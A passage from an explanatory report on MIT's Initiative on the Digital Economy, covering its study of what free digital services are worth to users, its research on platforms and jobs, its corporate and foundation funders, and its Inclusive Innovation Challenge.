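ln(odds of keeping Facebook) = 1.2 − 0.309 × ln(offer in dollars)

At an offer of $1, the last term is zero and the odds of keeping Facebook are about 3.3 to 1, so 77% of users would keep it. The typical user's price is the offer at which the odds are even. The left side is then zero, which gives a price of about $48 for a month without Facebook.

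The estimate was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, so the apparent fall could easily be chance. One reason for the uncertainty is that people differed so much. According to the 2016 equation, 28% would have turned down even $1,000.

The researchers also asked similar people the same question without any prospect of real payment. Their typical price in 2016 was $13.80, less than a third as much. The gap is a reason for caution about the larger part of the study, which used hypothetical questions to value other services. People answered those questions to unlock articles on news and entertainment sites, so they had little incentive to think hard.

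In those surveys, the typical American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. The figure was $322 for social media and $168 for music. For comparison, it was $44 for breakfast cereal.

The first figure reflects what people would demand to give up every search engine, not what they would pay for Google. Many people need search engines for work, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The figures also can't simply be added together, since the value of one service depends on which others are still available. The ranking is more believable than the amounts. A separate experiment, in which people compared services with one another and with losses of income, produced nearly the same order.

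The study makes a good case that GDP leaves out a great deal, but it does much less to explain why measured productivity had grown so slowly since the mid-2000s. Uncounted benefits could explain the slowdown only if they had grown faster than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that official figures had probably missed a lot in earlier periods too, and two surveys a year apart can't show whether the uncounted benefits were growing faster than they had in those periods.

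### Companies, platforms and data

The research on business models was closer to what the old Center for Digital Business had done. Westerman wanted to know what people mean by a company's "digital culture". The plan was to interview people at both traditional companies and those that had been digital from the start, turn their answers into measures of values and habits, and see how those measures were related. Westerman and Soule presented the project at the 2017 conference. Such interviews can give managers useful examples, but they can't easily show that culture made a company successful, because success also changes culture.

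Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University studied platforms. A marketplace becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and vice versa. A company may therefore do well to charge one group little and earn its money from the other, which would make little sense for an ordinary shop. Both had studied the subject before the IDE existed, and in its early years they mainly brought the ideas to executives, through the yearly summit and an online course based on *Platform Revolution*, a book they wrote with Sangeet Paul Choudary.

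Pentland was more worried about where platforms might lead. His project "Sustainable Digital Ecology" started from the danger that whoever had the biggest computers and the most personal data would dominate the economy. He expected such an economy to be unfair and unstable, with severe booms and busts. He thought governments with too much data were a similar danger. He was investigating networks whose members exchange things cooperatively, as an alternative to completely open markets.

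This proposal for how to design an economy is harder to test than a claim about runners. Pentland later worked on digital currencies with Alexander Lipton. In 2018 they argued in *Scientific American* that new financial networks could let people trade directly instead of through banks, but that the same technology could just as easily lead to extreme central control.

### How much of the research was about jobs?

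The IDE worked on more than 45 projects in 2016 and described five of them in its review of the year. Three were the studies of running, digital culture and digital ecology. The other two were closer to the founders' concerns, but none of the five was about workers losing their jobs to machines.

In one study, Brynjolfsson and Sagit Bar-Gill examined how income was distributed among eBay sellers and how that related to sales of popular and obscure products. They hoped to learn what drives inequality in the wider economy and how easily people move up or down. eBay is convenient to study because it records every sale, but its sellers run businesses, so their incomes are a poor guide to wages.

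Bar-Gill and Brynjolfsson later got clearer results from eBay on a different question. The company had introduced a data dashboard to sellers at random. In *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven* (2023), Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak found that access to the dashboard raised sellers' revenues by 3.6% on average. They acknowledged the IDE's financial support for Bar-Gill.

In the other project, Erina Ytsma asked whether the internet makes people less productive at work. In a 2014 survey by the recruitment company CareerBuilder, 24% of workers admitted to spending at least an hour a day on personal calls, emails or texts. The survey didn't measure how much work they would have done otherwise, and Ytsma set out to measure the effect of restricting internet access.

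The IDE chose the five projects itself, so they may not have been typical. The program of the May 2017 conference, MIT IDE's *The IDE Annual Conference* (2017), gives a broader sample. It lists 13 research talks, not counting the keynote and McAfee's talk on his new book with Brynjolfsson. Judging by the titles, only Meng Liu's talk, on grit, computerization and non-routine jobs, was directly about how computers change work. Ytsma's talk and Daniel Rock's, on the market value of companies' human capital, also concerned workers. The founders had built much of their argument on Moore's Law, and Thompson spoke about what would make computers faster after it ended.

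In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used 23 questions to judge how suitable the tasks in some 900 occupations were for machine learning. According to MIT IDE, they concluded that people should worry less about machines taking over whole occupations and think more about redesigning jobs. This was closer to Autor's view that machines replace tasks than to the alarm of *Race Against the Machine*. But the study predated today's generative AI, and it assessed what machines could do, not how many jobs had disappeared. Brynjolfsson's later research with payroll records came closer to counting lost jobs.

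Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work the IDE also featured in 2018, found that robots mostly replaced workers between the ages of 36 and 55. Countries that were aging faster, and so had fewer such workers relative to older people, adopted robots more quickly. *Race Against the Machine* had argued that better machines had left workers behind, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a shortage of workers was part of the reason for using the machines.

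## Who paid for it, and what did they receive?

Companies, foundations and wealthy individuals paid for the IDE. Companies got early access to research, help from students and contact with MIT's faculty. Foundations and individuals supported the IDE's general work, some of its research and a $1 million prize. Some of the amounts are public, but too few to show how much the IDE depended on technology companies.

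### The first grants and gifts

The IDE inherited some of its supporters, such as Suruga Bank, from the Center for Digital Business. The table shows the main new commitments in order.

| Date | Supporter | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Ford Foundation | $500,000 | General support for a year |
| May 2015 | Accenture | Not stated | Five-year founding membership |
| About 2015 | Rockefeller Foundation | $250,000 | Innovation prize |
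| October 2015 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Not stated | Innovation prize |
| May 2017 | Google.org | $500,000 | Innovation prize |
| October 2017 | Ford Foundation | $150,000 | Public discussion of the future of work |

The first Ford grant ran from July 2014 to June 2015, according to the Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Sloan School of Management*. Core support pays for an organization's general work, so the IDE could spend it more freely than a grant for one project. The second grant was also core support but had a narrower aim. The foundation emphasized the future of work for low- and middle-wage workers in its *Core support for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy*.

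Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, was the first to join the IDE as a founding member, the top tier of membership. The company had revenues of $30 billion in its 2014 fiscal year, and much of its business was helping other companies adopt digital technology. In its announcement, Accenture (2015) attributed the partnership to a shared interest in new business models and mentioned job growth only when describing the IDE's work.

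The Schmidts' gift was a surprise, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2015). Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, was co-chairing a session with Brynjolfsson and McAfee at the launch of Solve, an MIT program on major world problems. The IDE had just announced its prize, which already had support from the Rockefeller and Joyce foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation recorded its $250,000 grant as support for finding innovations that could help low-income workers.

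Schmidt also announced the grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, this time as chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. MIT Sloan's *Eric Schmidt, Speaker DeLeo participate in MIT panel on economic inclusion* (2017) describes the event, a discussion of job skills with the speaker of the Massachusetts House of Representatives.

### The supporters in 2016

By the end of 2016 the IDE had one founding member, 23 other corporate members and seven foundations, according to its *2016 Year in Review*. About a third of the 23 mainly sold technology, including Amazon, Microsoft, Adobe and the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Most of the others were more likely to buy technology, including three American insurers (MassMutual, Northwestern Mutual and Prudential), the drug company Merck, the cement maker LafargeHolcim and the *Boston Globe*.

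The foundations that funded the initiative were Ford, Google.org, Hitachi, Joyce, Markle, NASDAQ and Rockefeller. The named individual donors were Steven Denning, Joseph Eastin, Brad Feld and Amy Batchelor, Joël Andre Ornstein, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Jeff and Leisl Wilke. Other individuals gave anonymously.

Foundations paid for some of the research closest to the IDE's original purpose. Markle sponsored a project on how digital technology affects American workers' earnings. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2016) called this an "under-studied yet critical issue" in *Digital Technologies and Their Impact on the Earnings Prospects of American Workers*. Markle also funded the study of what Facebook is worth to its users.

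The 2016 review gives no amounts for these supporters and no total budget, so the shares of the budget that came from companies and from anonymous donors are unknown.

Companies now typically join for several years at $50,000 a year, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Corporate Membership*. At that rate, the 23 ordinary members in 2016 would have contributed $1.15 million that year, slightly more than the IDE gave away in prize money. The fee may have been different then, and this rough estimate leaves out Accenture and any research that members paid for separately.

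### What companies received

Membership fees paid for the IDE's researchers, staff, events and running costs. In return, companies received early access to findings, invitations to events, and introductions to MIT researchers and to graduates they might hire. A company that also wanted a joint research project could sign a separate contract, according to the IDE's 2018 brochure *Become a Corporate Member of the MIT IDE*. The ordinary fee therefore did not cover a study on a subject of the company's choice.

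Some companies also sent people to work at the IDE. Its two visiting scientists in 2016 came from Capgemini Consulting and Suruga Bank.

Accenture got more for its founding membership. It could join research projects, help plan the IDE's research, mentor students and take part in a special fellowship program. In May 2016 Paul Daugherty, an Accenture executive, gave a keynote at the IDE's annual conference. The IDE later started two lines of research with Accenture and began planning two more.

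The Analytics Lab, or A-Lab, was probably the most practical benefit. Student teams spent a semester on a problem from a company or other organization, using its data, then presented their results to an audience of executives, entrepreneurs and other experts. Students did 21 projects in the fall of 2016, on subjects from online shopping to workplace safety. The winning team analyzed written records and sensor data to judge the quality of locomotive repairs and predict when the engines would next need work.

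Supporters and other partners proposed most of the course's projects, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Raising the Bar in 2017* (2017). This suited both sides because students need real data and companies are often short of analysts. By 2025, almost 1,000 students had worked on more than 200 projects, according to the Initiative.

### Advisers, donors and judges

Seven people sat on the IDE's advisory board at the end of 2016. Four were leaders of technology companies: Carl Bass of Autodesk, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet. The others were James Manyika, who directed the research institute of the consulting firm McKinsey, and two Nobel laureates in economics, Robert Solow and Michael Spence. By 2018 the board had three more members, from Mozilla, JP Morgan Asset Management and the board of Walmart.

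The IDE also had an executive committee of donors and its main contacts at the companies and foundations that supported it. The 2016 review doesn't explain what the committee decided. The committee may have had a say in budgets and research plans, or it may have served mostly to keep supporters informed.

Several donors had more than one role. Schmidt was a donor and an adviser while chairing Alphabet, whose philanthropic arm also gave money. Eastin ran ISN, a corporate member. Feld was one of the judges for the innovation prize.

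Other supporters also helped judge the prize. MIT Sloan's *New groundbreaking MIT IDE Inclusive Innovation Competition* (2016) names 12 of the first-round judges, and six of them worked for supporters: Google.org, GMAC, Joyce, NASDAQ, Prudential and Rockefeller. The final panel was due to include Joyce's president and the whole advisory board, and therefore Schmidt. Funders often help judge the prizes they pay for, which is a problem mainly when a judge has a stake in one of the applicants. Under the first-round rules, such an application went to someone else.

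### The Inclusive Innovation Challenge

Three of the five grants and gifts in the table went to the Inclusive Innovation Challenge (IIC), which the IDE first called a competition. Businesses and nonprofits of any size, from almost any country, could enter if their work improved the prospects of people with low or middle incomes.

When the IDE announced the prize in October 2015, its planned categories included "income enablement and wage equality" and public-sector programs. Neither was among the four categories it chose by the following March:

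- **Skills:** training people for new kinds of work
- **Matching:** connecting people with jobs
- **Humans + Machines:** using technology to make workers more productive
- **New Models:** running a business in a way that creates opportunities for workers

The IDE received 243 applications from 35 countries. At least five judges scored each one on four traits, from 0 to 5. Because no judge could read every application, an applicant might have lost simply by getting strict judges. The organizers therefore adjusted the scores, using a method that the Inclusive Innovation Challenge (2016) explained to applicants. It amounts to this formula:

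adjusted score = overall mean + (score − judge's mean) × (overall standard deviation ÷ judge's standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose a strict judge's scores average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the judge gives one application a 2. That is a low score, but it is two standard deviations above the judge's average. If the overall average is 3 and the overall standard deviation is 0.8, the adjusted score is 4.6.

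The adjustment is fair if every judge reads applications of similar quality. A judge who happened to get a strong batch would rightly give high scores, and the formula would lower those scores. Having five judges for each application makes this less of a problem. A separate committee chose the winners from the top applications and did not have to follow the scores.

There were 24 winners, about one in ten applicants. Four received $125,000 each and 20 received $25,000 each, according to MIT Sloan's *MIT’s inaugural Inclusive Innovation Competition awards $1 million to organizations harnessing technology* (2016). MIT News' *Innovation for everyone* (2016) reports only 20 cash winners, apparently leaving out four "Judges' Choice" awards that are needed to bring the total to $1 million.

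One of the top winners, 99Degrees Custom, made sportswear in Lawrence, Massachusetts. It had partly automated its production line to compete with factories in low-wage countries while paying its 50 employees a living wage. Iora Health hired health coaches for their empathy and supported them with its own software. Year Up trained low-income young adults for professional jobs, and Laboratoria trained women in Latin America as programmers. Some of the smaller prizes, worth $25,000 each, went to organizations that had little need for the money, such as the software giant SAP, which won for its coding lessons in Africa.

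There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the prize helped workers. The winners' later success would not be good evidence, because applicants had to show that their work was already effective and their finances were sound. A better test would compare winners with applicants that narrowly missed out. The judges' scores would help identify those applicants, but the comparison would be less reliable because the committee could depart from the scores.

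The prize continued to attract money. Google.org, Joyce, Eastin and ISN helped pay for the 2017 round, according to MIT Sloan. By November 2019 the IDE was awarding $1.6 million a year, including four prizes of $250,000. McAfee and Brynjolfsson had helped to start the conversation about technology with *Race Against the Machine* in 2011. In 2019 McAfee told MIT News that this conversation had been "too pessimistic" and too focused on automation taking jobs.

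### Could the sponsors influence the research?

Technology companies have a stake in research on technology and jobs, because if economists show that software is putting people out of work, governments may decide to tax or regulate the companies that sell it. A sponsor can affect what the public learns without interfering with a study. Researchers may avoid a question that would annoy a funder, or choose one because a company has offered them data.

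Google had the most visible connections to the IDE, through Schmidt and Google.org. The IDE's finding that people value search engines very highly also suited Google, but Markle funded that study, and a finding that suits a sponsor isn't necessarily biased.

One safeguard is MIT's general policy that its researchers must be free to publish their results. A sponsor therefore can't simply suppress an unwelcome study, and other academics can check the methods. Most of the IDE's researchers also held posts elsewhere at MIT and didn't depend on the IDE for their jobs. Some of their work, such as Aral's study of false news on Twitter, was awkward for technology companies. While Amazon and Microsoft were members, Pentland was warning about the power of those with the most data and computers.

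The variety of funders is another safeguard. The Ford Foundation and Amazon presumably wanted different things from the IDE, and a researcher who lost one sponsor could look for another. This protection is weaker if one kind of sponsor provides most of the money, and the IDE's published figures are too incomplete to rule that out.

Neither safeguard has much effect on which questions get studied. Little of the early research was directly about how computers change work, the founders' original subject. The researchers may have been more interested in other things, but companies could also propose student projects and pay for joint research, and Accenture could help plan the research itself. No labor union was listed as a supporter, so it was mostly up to the foundations to speak for workers on the executive committee.
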